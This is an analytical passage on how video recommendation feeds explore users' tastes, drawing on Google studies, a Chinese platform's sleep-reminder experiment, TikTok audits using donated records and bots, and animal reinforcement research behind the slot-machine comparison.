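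A better-designed trial would also end sooner for users who skip the first video, because the probability that the topic suits them falls from 10% to about 1.2%. The platform could show the other four videos only to users who liked the first. The trial would then lose an average of 0.32 likes instead of 1.6, and the platform would recover them after about nine more videos. Users who dislike the topic would see an average of 1.3 unwanted trial videos instead of 4.5. Real trials need to be longer because the evidence is weaker. People skip videos on topics they like, and few topics are as clearly right or wrong for someone as the one in this example.

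### Testing a new video on an audience

The platform in the example lacked information about the user, but it can also lack information about a video. Nobody has liked or skipped a newly uploaded video, so a system that relies on such reactions can't evaluate it until some people have seen it. Those first viewers are a test audience, even if the platform has detailed data on their tastes.

Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), a team at Google, describe a large recommendation platform that reserves some slots for new videos, which would otherwise lose to videos with an established record. Once a new video has attracted enough positive reactions, it "graduates" and competes with everything else. The team ranked the new videos using a form of Thompson sampling adapted to large neural networks. This method estimates both how likely a user is to engage with a video and how uncertain that estimate is.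 The uncertainty depended on the video's age and popularity, not on how active the user had been.

This kind of exploration therefore doesn't fade as the platform gets to know someone. Suppose that 100,000 people each watch 200 videos a day, and that creators upload 10,000 videos a day, each of which needs 200 test viewers. The tests take up 2 million of the 20 million daily views, or 10% of the average feed. That share stays at 10% for as long as the uploads continue, whether the users joined yesterday or ten years ago. (These figures are invented. Researchers have tried to measure the real share of exploratory videos on TikTok by auditing feeds.)

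The two kinds of test also benefit different people. A user who is shown a new topic might gain a new interest, but when the platform tests a bad video on 200 people, they each waste a few seconds so that everyone else can avoid it. Testing a good video mostly benefits its creator and the much larger audience that sees it later. The platform can waste less of viewers' time by choosing people who are likely to enjoy the video, such as cooking fans for a new recipe. But a badly made recipe video will disappoint cooking fans too, and the platform may not know that it is badly made until they have seen it.

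### Google's experiments with more exploration

Companies usually evaluate a change to the feed with an A/B test, making the change for a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. Bi and colleagues report that such tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement, or even a fall. One reason is that the tests can miss the main benefit, because once the first group has discovered a good new video, the system can recommend it to everyone, including the comparison group. An experiment can avoid this by dividing up the videos as well as the users, so that one group's discoveries don't reach the other. Bi and colleagues measured experimentally how exploration affects the stock of videos available to recommend, then linked growth in that stock to users' long-term experience. They concluded that the benefits of exploration outweigh its short-term downsides.

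*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Google study, found that exploring users' interests can bring benefits sooner. It tested three ways of making a recommender explore more. The first rewarded the system for spreading its recommendations more evenly over the available items. The second increased the reward, multiplying it by four in the live test, when a user responded well to an item from a topic they hadn't engaged with in the past week. The system got no bonus for showing an unfamiliar item that the user ignored. The third kept this bonus and also marked the items in each user's history that had revealed a new interest, so that the system could use them in later recommendations.

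The table compares the original system with the even spread and the extra credit. The first three columns come from past user records, and the last comes from live tests. Topic diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that are on different topics. A successful surprise is an item on a topic new to the user that drew a positive response.

| System | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Successful surprises | Enjoyment of the platform |
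|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | |
| More even spread (stronger version) | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | slightly worse |
| Extra credit for successful surprises | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | significantly better |

Both methods made the recommendations less accurate, and the two sets of recommendations were about equally varied. Only the extra credit, which produced more successful surprises, increased people's enjoyment. It also brought them back to the platform on more days. Marking the discoveries in users' histories improved both measures further. A weaker version of the even spread had no significant effect on enjoyment. If people stayed longer because unwanted items made the good ones more appealing, the even spread should have done well, since it produced plenty of variety and more misses. This is useful but not decisive evidence against that idea, because a separate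 ranking system reordered the recommendations before anyone saw them and may have removed many of the misses. Enjoyment was also an internal company metric, which may reflect people's behaviour more than their opinions.

Neither study names the platform, but the description of a service with billions of users fits YouTube, where Google researchers later ran similar tests for *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024). Those tests took into account whether a user wanted something new or familiar. A platform that can tell which one a user wants could do more of its exploring when people are likely to welcome it.

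Engineers elsewhere also treat unwanted trial items as a problem. *UnifiedRL* (2024), which describes another large video recommender, says that traditional exploration methods sometimes produce recommendations so unusual that users leave the platform, which it calls "unacceptable". Those methods also often needed five days or more to collect enough data. A company that thought unwanted videos kept people scrolling would have had less reason to look for a method that showed fewer of them.

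### The sleep reminders that kept people watching

In a 2022 experiment, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, it boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. These users hadn't asked for the videos, and they used the app more, which seems at first to support the popular suspicion that feeds deliberately mix in content people dislike. But each user's boost ended after one reminder, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user gets in a day.

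*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who weren't. About 18% of the eligible users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, the eligible users used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. After the campaign ended, their overall use remained almost 1% higher for about six weeks, and their late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

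Luo and colleagues explain this as *forced exploration*. They think the ranking system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it showed them little of it, and they had few chances to correct the estimate by reacting. In their model, revising the recommendations has a downside for the platform, so it does this only when the evidence has moved its estimate far enough. Ordinary use never provided enough evidence, but people's reactions to the reminders did. The system then gave them a feed that suited them better, and they watched more.

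The feed changed even after the boost ended, as it should have if this is right. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the first group's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group's, and the share of anime was 2.5% higher. The share of book videos fell by 2.4% and that of car videos by 1.8%. In general, the categories that gained most had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in the feeds of celebrity fans.

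Luo and colleagues consider several rival explanations:

- **Persuasion, novelty or a brief reminder effect.** The reminders might have made late-night entertainment seem more attractive, or might simply have been something new. These effects should have faded quickly or been limited to the reminders themselves, but the changes lasted for weeks and spread to other categories.
- **Habit.** People who had watched more during the campaign might have kept it up afterwards. That would explain more viewing of the same kind, but not such an orderly change in the mix of recommendations.
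- **Advertising.** The reminders might have worked as adverts for celebrity content. In that case, users should have become more willing to watch celebrity-related videos in particular. Instead, they became more willing to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities.
- **Attachment to the app.** Seeing a friendly celebrity might have made people like the platform more. But they didn't watch more live streams, which the short-video ranking system doesn't select. Luo and colleagues can't completely rule this explanation out.

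The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign raised usage, but the evidence for the explanation is less direct because Luo and colleagues couldn't observe the system's estimates of each user's preferences. Celebrity entertainment's share rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than gaming's, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The model also predicts the strongest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a reminder because of the boost, which is a surprisingly large effect for one video of under 30 seconds.

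Even if forced exploration is the right explanation, the experiment isn't evidence that disliked content holds attention. Under that explanation, the reminder videos raised engagement because users responded well to them, even though they hadn't requested them. If people had swiped them away, the system would have learned to show less content of that kind.

The only evidence of that is how users behaved, though, because nobody asked them whether they were glad to have watched more. The campaign was based on the assumption that sleep would be better for them.

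### When trial videos should disappear

If a feed shows unwanted videos in order to explore, they should become rarer as the system's uncertainty about the user's tastes falls. New users should see more of them than long-standing users. An unfamiliar topic should appear a few times and then go away unless the user responds to it. Under Thompson sampling, a topic the user has rejected a hundred times should hardly ever return. By contrast, a platform that added unwanted videos because they held people's attention would have no reason to stop once it had learned someone's tastes well. It could even choose topics it was sure the person disliked.

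The first of two main exceptions is that tastes change. Someone who skipped every video about babies last year may have one now, so an old rejection becomes weaker evidence over time and there is reason to show the topic again. Chen and colleagues built this into their definition of a new topic. In their data, 19% of cases qualified for the bonus when they looked back a week, as they did in the live test, compared with 12% when they looked back a year. A user might therefore see the same unwanted topic return occasionally because the system was checking whether their tastes had changed.

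The other exception is new videos. However well the platform knows its users, it has to show a new video to some of them to learn who likes it. Every feed should therefore still contain some unwanted videos, mostly recent uploads with few views. A crude rule such as epsilon-greedy would also keep adding older ones, because it continues to choose at random after the platform has nothing left to learn.

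Users can't easily tell which videos are trials, because ordinary prediction errors look the same. On the Chinese platform, a typical user watches only about 120 of their 400 daily videos for five seconds or more, but this doesn't show how many of the other 280 were trials. Researchers with access to people's activity records could learn more by checking how old each skipped video was, how many views it had at the time, and how the user had reacted to the same topic before. Exploration would be a good explanation if the skipped videos were mostly new uploads or on unfamiliar topics, but a poor one if they were mostly popular videos on topics the user had recently and repeatedly rejected.

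## What audits of TikTok feeds find

Researchers outside TikTok can't see its predictions or the videos it considered but didn't show, so they study its feed in two other ways. In a *data donation* study, users download their activity records from the platform and give them to researchers. These records come from people with real tastes, but researchers don't control what those people do. In a *sock-puppet audit*, researchers run automated accounts (bots) with scripted behaviour and record what the platform shows them. This allows proper experiments, but bots have no tastes of their own.

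### How much of a feed matches known interests

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of the feed is exploration. They had records that 347 TikTok users had obtained through their right under European law to see their personal data. They analyzed the first 1,000 videos on file for each of 220 users.

The team labelled a video "exploit" if TikTok seemed to have chosen it because of the user's known interests. The rule has seven conditions, which reduce to these four:

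- One of the previous 50 videos had the same creator.
- The video shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end.
- It shared a hashtag with any earlier video that the user had saved as a favourite.
- It had a link to an account that the user followed.

A video that met at least one condition was "exploit", and every other video was "explore".

The rule classified just over half of the videos as "exploit". Some would have met a condition by coincidence, so the team also swapped videos between users at random and applied the rule to the scrambled feeds, where 20% of videos still counted as "exploit". The figure was 31% for five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities. After allowing for coincidental matches, Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30% to 50% of the videos.

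Subtracting the full 20% removes too much, because only videos that TikTok chose for some other reason can match by coincidence. Suppose TikTok chose a fraction x of the videos to suit the user's interests, and the rule catches all of them, plus 20% of the rest:

x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 37.5%

But the rule probably misses some. If it catches only 70% of the videos that TikTok chose to suit the user:

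0.7x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 60%

The true share could therefore be above the published range. Nobody knows how many such videos the rule misses, because counting them would require knowing why TikTok showed each one.

### Why "explore" doesn't mean "disliked"

The "explore" category contains every video the rule can't explain, including any experiments by TikTok but also many other videos.

Some will be well-chosen videos that the rule fails to recognise. A user who loves dogs might get a dog video with no hashtags, or one whose hashtags don't match those on earlier dog videos. The last dog video might have appeared 60 videos ago, outside the 50 that the rule checks. TikTok might also recommend a video because people with similar tastes enjoyed it, even if it shares no hashtag or creator with anything the user has seen. The rule can also link unrelated videos because they share a hashtag.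 *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) shows two TikTok videos with the hashtag #reddye, one about dyeing hair red and the other about food colouring.

The "explore" group will also include popular videos that TikTok shows to nearly everyone, and videos shown because of ordinary prediction errors. None of these labels depends on whether the user enjoyed the video. A user may find a new favourite comedian through an "explore" video, or be sick of cooking when an "exploit" video brings a sixth recipe.

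The donors' behaviour supports this. Vombatkere and colleagues compared 40 users with the highest "exploit" shares (74% on average) with 40 who had the lowest (31%). If "explore" videos were mostly unwanted, the low-exploit group should have skipped more. They left 9% of videos within a second, compared with 11% in the high-exploit group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did watch a smaller proportion of each video (84% compared with 93%), but that gap is partly built into the method, because watching a video to the end can make later videos count as "exploit".

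Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that TikTok shows so many "explore" videos either to learn more about users or to retain them by going beyond their known interests. The second reason is fairly close to the popular suspicion that feeds deliberately mix in content people dislike, but the study didn't test it, and people may enjoy videos outside their known interests.

The "exploit" share also stayed roughly constant after the first hundred videos. If most "explore" videos were trials to learn a user's tastes, their share should have fallen as TikTok learned them. Perhaps TikTok had learned most of what it could within a hundred videos, or many of the trials were tests of new uploads, which keep arriving. The records may also have started too late to show the learning. Vombatkere and colleagues describe them as covering the first thousand videos each user saw on TikTok, but Masood and colleagues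 note that such records typically go back only about six months.

### Bots with a single interest

Researchers can give a bot a single interest, which makes it easier to tell which videos are off-topic. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues at Northeastern University set up bot accounts and gave each one interest, either cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on its topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. ChatGPT decided whether each video was on topic, using its description, hashtags and similar text.

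In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) gave their bots much broader interests. They used a list of popular hashtags about films, food, gaming, pets, comedy and relationships, and counted how many videos had at least one of them.

| Feed | What counted as a match | Share of videos that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Real users (Vombatkere and colleagues) | Any condition in the "exploit" rule | just over 50% |
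| Bots acting at random (Vombatkere and colleagues) | The same rule | 31% |
| Scrambled feeds (Vombatkere and colleagues) | The same rule | 20% |
| Cooking account (Kaplan and colleagues) | ChatGPT judged it to be about cooking | 44.5% |
| Sports betting account (Kaplan and colleagues) | ChatGPT judged it to be about sports betting | 44.5% |
| Fitness account (Kaplan and colleagues) | ChatGPT judged it to be about fitness | 38% |
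| Bots with broad interests (Mosnar and colleagues) | A hashtag on the preset list | about 36% |

These figures measure different things, although they look similar. A bot that watches film, food, pet and comedy videos should find matches much more easily than one that watches only betting videos. For comparison, accounts that skipped everything got 8.5% cooking videos and 1.5% each of fitness and betting. Within 200 videos, TikTok was clearly responding to what the single-interest accounts watched.

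Even so, 55% to 62% of the videos in their feeds were about something else, and the accounts had skipped every such video. This is the clearest measurement of a feed with many items of a kind that an account has consistently skipped. The off-topic share is somewhat too high for cooking, because ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a test against human judges. Correcting for its mistakes would raise the share of cooking videos to roughly 54%.

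The remainder has several innocent explanations. The accounts were new, so TikTok had good reason to keep looking for other interests. Real people nearly always have more than one, and even keen cooks might tire of seeing only recipes. Variety rules would also limit how many cooking videos could appear together. Adverts and livestreams may also account for some of the remainder. When Mosnar and colleagues ran their bots on TikTok's website, about one video in four was an advert and about one in twenty was a livestream. The audits can't show how much each factor contributed.

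### What real users watch and skip

Masood and colleagues avoided the problems with hashtags by analysing the videos themselves. They collected records from 100 users and analysed 2.65 million of the videos in those records. An AI model converted each video's images and sound into 100 numbers, so that videos with similar content had similar numbers. The team then sorted the videos into 100 clusters, such as pets, make-up tutorials and talk-show clips. Twelve clusters had no clear theme, but the method worked reasonably well. When 22 volunteers saw two pairs of videos and were asked which pair came from a single cluster, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

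On an average day, a user saw 332 videos, and those the team could analyse came from about 52 of the 100 clusters. But half of the user's watch time went to five clusters, and 80% to twenty.

Masood and colleagues chose the top five clusters by what the user had watched most that day. Even a person with no preferences would have a top five, because a few long videos can put a cluster near the top. So this finding may not mean that the feed has a small core of things the user likes, surrounded by a lot of filler.

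The top five also kept changing, with about four of them different from the previous day's on average. Picking five of the 52 clusters at random each day would give about 4.5 new ones, so a user's favourites were only slightly more stable than random choices. Over six months, a typical user's overall top five accounted for only 21% of their watch time. Users don't necessarily dislike the clusters they ignore today, since one of them may well be in tomorrow's top five.

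Masood and colleagues conclude that TikTok relies heavily on a few topics each day and rotates them over time. That may be right, but they measure watch time, which also depends on the user's mood. A person might get the same mix of videos on Monday and Tuesday but spend longer watching football on Tuesday because they are more interested in it that day.

Donated records don't include watch times, but they show when each video started, so the study's team could usually infer how long the user had spent on it. Users left about half of the videos before a tenth of the way through. Vombatkere and colleagues found a skip rate of only 9% to 11%, mostly because they counted only videos that users left within one second. So the share of a TikTok feed that is unwanted, in the sense of skipped, could be described as a tenth or a half, depending on how quickly a user has to leave a video for it to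 count.

The team then tried to predict whether a user would get past the first tenth of a video. The model used the video's content, the time, who the user was and how long they had been scrolling. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. TikTok has far more information and presumably does better. But if its predictions are anywhere near this unreliable, a feed will contain many skipped videos even if TikTok is trying to avoid them.

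### The videos before and after a like

Masood and colleagues used about 83,000 likes to test whether liking a video immediately brings more of the same, as many users believe. For each like, they measured how different the liked video was from the videos just before and after it. The scale has no natural unit, but in one example, two gaming videos were 28 points apart and each was about 57 points from a concert video.

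The videos after a like resembled the liked video *less* than those before it. Over the nearest ten videos on each side, the average gap was 4.60 points. It was 0.78 over the nearest 50 and 0.35 over the nearest 100. Multiplying each average by the number of videos shows where the difference lies:

10 × 4.60 = 46

50 × 0.78 = 39

100 × 0.35 = 35

The whole effect occurs within ten videos of the like. The pattern was the same for about 40,000 shares.

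Masood and colleagues suggest two explanations for this pattern other than the one a suspicious user might reach, that TikTok deliberately follows a good video with a bad one. A series of similar videos may make people more inclined to like one of them, or TikTok may treat a like as a peak of engagement and begin to explore more.

A variety rule can't produce this pattern alone, because it spaces out similar videos before a like as well as after it. For example, TikTok might show three cooking videos in a row before a rule forces a change of subject. If the user is equally likely to like any of the three, the liked video will on average have one cooking video before it and one after. But if people usually wait until the third before tapping "like", the liked video will usually have two before it and none after. The first explanation and an ordinary variety rule can therefore together account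 for the result, even if TikTok doesn't react to the like.

The result could also come from videos that users found for themselves. Each entry in the records gives only a date and a link, so the records don't show whether a video came from the For You feed, a search or a creator's profile. Suppose someone searches for a pancake recipe, watches four videos, likes the best one and goes back to the feed. The videos before the like will be very similar to it and the ones after won't be, even though TikTok has changed nothing. This would also explain why the effect is so brief.

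The idea that TikTok explores more after a like fits the timing less well. TikTok's website loads 5 to 11 videos at a time, so it has often chosen the next few before the user taps "like". If the app works similarly, any response to the like would often start several videos later, and there's no obvious reason for it to end by the tenth video. Some likes come at the end of a batch, though, so the timing doesn't rule the idea out.

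Bots could provide a better test, because a script rather than a mood decides when they like something. In experiments by Mosnar and colleagues, bots that liked videos on their preset interests at first got fewer such videos. The share rose only after about 1,000 videos, but then it rose sharply. This looks as if TikTok responded to likes by trying out other topics. But when the team requested the bots' data from TikTok, most of the likes were missing. Likes that real people made on the website were missing too, so the ranking system may never have received them.

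*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) used the Android app instead. After about 100 videos, an account that liked pet videos had received three times as many as an account that only scrolled, and an account that liked sports videos had received twice as many. Both accounts then stopped liking videos and skipped everything, but they kept getting pet and sports videos at the same rate over the next 50 videos. This is a small demonstration, with only one account per topic, but it suggests that likes do affect the feed, though not within the next ten videos.

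People don't necessarily dislike videos that differ from what they usually watch. Masood and colleagues also asked people to rate the videos in a ten-minute TikTok session. The ratings were slightly higher when the session differed more from what the person had watched before.

### What happens when an account rejects a topic

If TikTok deliberately kept disliked videos in people's feeds, a feed might change little after someone rejects a topic. This is hard to test because no two accounts have the same history, so a difference between their feeds might have nothing to do with the rejection.

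Kaplan and colleagues solved this problem by cloning accounts. They recorded the data the TikTok app sent about the videos an account had watched, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it to TikTok again. In a test with cooking videos, they then collected the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for each account. Four clones got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

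The first experiment used six clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. Two kept watching them, two skipped them and two marked them "Not Interested". The table combines the 400 videos that each pair saw.

| Response to cooking videos | Share of feed about cooking | Change compared with watching |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | 30.5% | |
| Skipping | 16% | −47.5% |
| "Not Interested" | 4.75% | −84.4% |

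Both responses worked, but the button worked much better, even though the accounts that used it watched each cooking video before rejecting it. This supports Narayanan's advice about trashy videos.

The button reduced the share of cooking videos to about 4.75%, similar to the level in feeds with no personalisation. Someone who sees 332 videos a day would still get about 16 cooking videos, and a user who had asked for no more of them could reasonably feel that the button didn't work. Kaplan and colleagues also suggest that users may say the button failed because its effect, though real, was smaller than they expected. The button is also hard to find, because users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu.

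The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each of the three topics. "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs. The other runs showed no clear difference. Rejecting a topic generally made it less common, the opposite of what one would expect if TikTok were using rejected topics to hold people's attention.

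The experiment can't show whether rejecting a topic reduces the total number of unwanted videos in a person's feed. The accounts skipped everything else as well, so the videos that replaced cooking were also unwanted. A real user would probably have watched some of them, which would have helped TikTok make better recommendations.

### When rejected topics return

In the last phase, one account in each pair kept rejecting the topic for another 200 videos, while the other began to watch it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than the one that kept rejecting it.

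| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The accounts in the table stopped pressing the button and began to watch every video they saw on the rejected topic, and TikTok responded by showing them more. The results therefore don't show that TikTok restores rejected topics unprompted, although Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, the university's own report on the study, warns that such topics "may begin popping up again within minutes after stopping".

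Researchers could test this by having an account reject cooking 200 times and then checking its feed without sending any new signals. Kaplan and colleagues already used such a method to test the clones, requesting upcoming videos without telling TikTok whether anyone watched them. If cooking gradually returned, TikTok would be forgetting the rejections or ignoring them. That could still be exploration, since people's tastes change, but it would be closer to what users complain about.

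The results may differ between topics partly because some topics came up more often. In feeds with no personalisation, 17 of 200 videos were about cooking and only three were about betting, so an account ready to watch cooking again would usually have had more chances to do so than one ready to watch betting again. The test could also miss small relapses. If one account was shown four videos on the topic, the other would have needed to be shown about 15 for the test to detect a difference.

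Whether a relapse is a fault depends on what the "Not Interested" button is for. If people use it to indicate their current taste, later watching is good evidence that their taste has changed, and a helpful system should respond. But someone who is trying to stop gambling might press the button for protection against their own future behaviour. In terms of the two-selves model, the reflective self pressed the button and the impulsive self watched the videos, and in one of the five betting runs TikTok's feed followed the watching rather than the button press. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a company breaks the European Union's Digital Services Act if it offers a button that doesn't work as labelled. TikTok didn't respond to the outlet's request for comment.

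Rejected videos sometimes come back on Kuaishou, another Chinese short-video platform. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) studied a month of records from 2022, focusing on the 29% of users who had reported a video, or asked the platform not to recommend one, at least once. About 8% of these users later saw a video again after rejecting or reporting it, but such cases made up only about one in a thousand repeat viewings. That looks more like an imperfect filter than a way to keep people scrolling, though the records don't show why the videos came back.

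The Kuaishou data also show how much the bots differ from real users. Even in this group, 60% of people rejected or reported fewer than one video in a thousand, whereas the bots rejected every video on a topic. People also don't always reject videos quickly. They watched about the same proportion of the videos they rejected as of the others, so De Toni and colleagues conclude that engagement is a poor guide to what users consider unwanted.

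### How long the findings stay true

TikTok changes often, so an audit describes it only as it was at the time. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier audits, one by Vombatkere and colleagues and a 2022 study by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman. This took about nine person-months. The link to the first team's code was dead, the second team's code was missing essential parts, and TikTok's website had changed so much that the old programs wouldn't have run. TikTok banned five of the team's bots towards the end of the experiment and another fifteen afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to give up.

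The earlier studies found that following accounts influenced the feed most, but in 2025 the strongest influence was how long the bots watched. It isn't clear whether TikTok had changed its ranking or the methods caused the difference, particularly since TikTok's records were missing the follows as well as the likes. Any audit that relied on tapping buttons on the website may have the same problem, possibly including two of the five bots in the study by Vombatkere and colleagues, which liked and followed accounts there.

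Small choices in the analysis also greatly changed how much location seemed to matter. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags in the feeds of bots in different countries. By a strict measure, the feeds in most other countries were only about a tenth as similar to the American feeds as the American feeds were to each other. When the team analyzed the same feeds but counted two videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag or part of one, the similarity was about 65% across countries and 80% to 90% among the American bots.

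Chance is another problem for small audits. Two of the American bots behaved identically, yet their feeds were only about 10% similar by the strict measure. A difference between two bots therefore means little without repeated runs. This seriously limits the experiment by Le and colleagues but is much less of a problem for the fifteen runs by Kaplan and colleagues.

Donated records avoid the artificial behaviour of bots, but they also go out of date. Masood and colleagues, whose donors were almost all aged 18 to 34, collected and analysed their records before TikTok's US ownership changed and before its new terms of service took effect on 22 January 2026. The bot experiments by Vombatkere and colleagues, which ended in January 2023, and by Mosnar and colleagues, from early 2025, also predate those changes. If the new owners have changed the ranking system, the shares found in these studies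 may no longer hold in the United States.

Researchers have not yet made full use of the donated records. The records list the videos in order and usually include how long the user spent on each, so researchers could count the switches between watched and skipped videos and compare them with a shuffled feed. The result would be clearer if the records also showed which videos came from searches.

Testing for exploration would be harder, because it requires the number of views a video had when the user saw it, and researchers normally look up the count afterwards. Masood and colleagues found that the average number of likes on the videos people saw fell over time, and took this as a sign that TikTok was learning more specific tastes. But the average would also fall if the feed tested more new uploads, and it might fall even if the feed hadn't changed, because the older videos had had longer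 to collect likes. Mosnar and colleagues found that the popularity of videos also fell for their comparison bots, which had expressed no particular interests.

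## Unpredictable rewards and the slot-machine comparison

An audit can count the unwanted videos in a feed, but it can't show whether they keep people scrolling. The best-known argument that they do compares the feed to a slot machine, and it also appears in lawsuits against the platforms. In this comparison, each swipe is a pull of the lever, and the player continues through many losing pulls because the next one might win. The argument's scientific authority comes from animal experiments, which compared something slightly different.

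### What the conditioning experiments found

In a typical experiment, an animal presses a lever for food, and a *schedule of reinforcement* determines which presses earn food. Under a *fixed-ratio* schedule, the animal needs the same number of presses for every reward. Under a *variable-ratio* schedule, the number changes unpredictably around a set average. A *random-ratio* schedule is nearly the same, but every press has an equal chance of being rewarded. *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*, a review of laboratory research, gives the example of a 5% chance per press, or one reward per 20 presses on average. Under an *interval* schedule, pressing has no effect after each reward until enough time has passed for another to become available.

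Random-ratio schedules produce fast, steady pressing, at higher rates than fixed-ratio or interval schedules, according to *Strain-specific changes in nucleus accumbens transcriptome and motivation for palatable food reward*, a study of mice that worked for milk. Animals on a fixed ratio tend to pause after each reward, when the next one is furthest away. On a random ratio, the next press is always as likely to earn a reward as any other, so the animal has no reason to pause at any particular point. Pressing is slower on interval schedules because extra presses soon stop earning more rewards, whereas an animal that presses twice as often on a variable-ratio schedule earns twice as many, according to *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*.

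The other classic finding is that when rewards stop, animals that were rewarded for only some presses keep trying longer than animals that were rewarded for every press. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and they make practical use of it. The rat experiment in *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues* used a variable-ratio schedule, whose unpredictability can help keep animals from giving up during a session.

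Part of the explanation may be that the animal takes longer to notice that rewards have stopped. If every press has been rewarded until now, a single failure is evidence of a change. If each press has a 5% chance of a reward, there is a 36% chance that any given 20 presses all fail, and a 5% chance that 60 do, so the animal needs dozens of failures before it has much reason to stop. Rewarding exactly every 20th press would also accustom the animal to failure, so some of the persistence comes from rewards being rare, whether or not they are irregular.

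*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* notes that habits are harder to produce with variable-ratio reward schedules than with variable-interval ones, although people who use the slot-machine comparison often say that variable-ratio rewards create mindless habits. The interval schedule is a better match for checking an app for replies, since checking again a second later rarely achieves anything. Much of the writing about variable rewards on social media is about this sort of checking. *Citizens Versus the Internet* lists messages, likes, matches and comments as the rewards, and reports that a co-founder of the dating app Tinder acknowledged being inspired by behaviourist research. *The Struggle for Human Attention* also compares likes to a jackpot. Even if these sources are right about notifications, that doesn't tell us whether bad videos make people watch a feed for longer.

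### From the lever to the swipe

In a video feed, the swipe corresponds to the lever press, a liked video to the food, and the seconds lost on an unwanted video to the effort of an unrewarded press. Any ranking system that makes unpredictable mistakes will put its users on something close to a random-ratio schedule, even if nobody planned it. The chance baseline, with 40% of videos liked, is one such schedule.

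The comparison fails in several places, including the effect of responding faster. Animals can earn food faster by pressing faster, but a liked video takes time to watch. If a user likes half the videos, watches each of those for 20 seconds, and dismisses each of the others in two seconds, they see about 2.7 liked videos a minute. Dismissing the others in one second would raise this only to 2.9, so the user and the platform gain little from faster responses.

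The platform cares more about how long the user stays, which many lever experiments don't measure. In the milk study, the researchers fixed each session at 60 minutes, so the mice's pressing shows how hard they worked during that time, not how long they would have stayed if they could leave.

A casino also needs losing spins because it has to pay out on the winning ones. A platform pays nothing extra when a user likes a video. It may run short of videos the user likes, but it has no reason to add ones the user dislikes unless they change what the user does next. A laboratory random-ratio schedule also keeps the same odds however the animal responds, whereas a ranking system is designed to use skips to improve later recommendations.

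*Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* argues that uncertain rewards help make social media addictive. It cites research in which animals on variable-ratio schedules later took more risks than animals on fixed-ratio ones, and in which animals that received amphetamines on a variable schedule sought the drug more. In both cases, the comparison was with a fixed schedule on which many presses also went unrewarded. The biggest gap is that neither comparison tests the suspicion about feeds, which would require comparing a feed with unwanted videos to one with fewer or none.

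### Surprise doesn't require bad videos

A feed can be unpredictable even if the user likes everything in it. The user might not know whether the next video will be a joke or a recipe, or whether it will be good or superb. The table uses invented scores for how much a user enjoys each video, with zero for an unwanted one.

| Feed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Every video 5 | 5 |
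| Surprising, nothing unwanted | Half 3, half 7 | 5 |
| Half replaced with duds | Half 0, half 5 | 2.5 |
| Duds offset by better videos | Half 0, half 10 | 5 |

Evidence that people prefer irregular rewards would be a reason to choose the second feed over the first, but not to choose the third, which is less predictable than the first but also half as good. The fourth makes up for its duds with videos that score 10, but a platform with enough of those videos could show only those.

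A rat experiment shows how researchers can separate unpredictability from the amount of reward. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats collected sugar pellets in an arena where the supply gradually ran down, and chose when to leave for another one. Two schedules had the same average reward rate at each point but differed in variability. The rats' risk preferences depended on how rich the environment was, so unpredictability doesn't have one fixed effect even in rats.

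Claims about people often go further than this. In DW's *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026), Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke says that unpredictability engages a part of the brain that evolved to forage for rare and uncertain rewards. The article also covers a review of 42 short-video studies, mostly of adolescents and young adults. The review's lead author, Marlene Ebster, told DW that there is still too little evidence to conclude that the platforms cause "extreme dopamine effects".

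### How duds could lengthen a session

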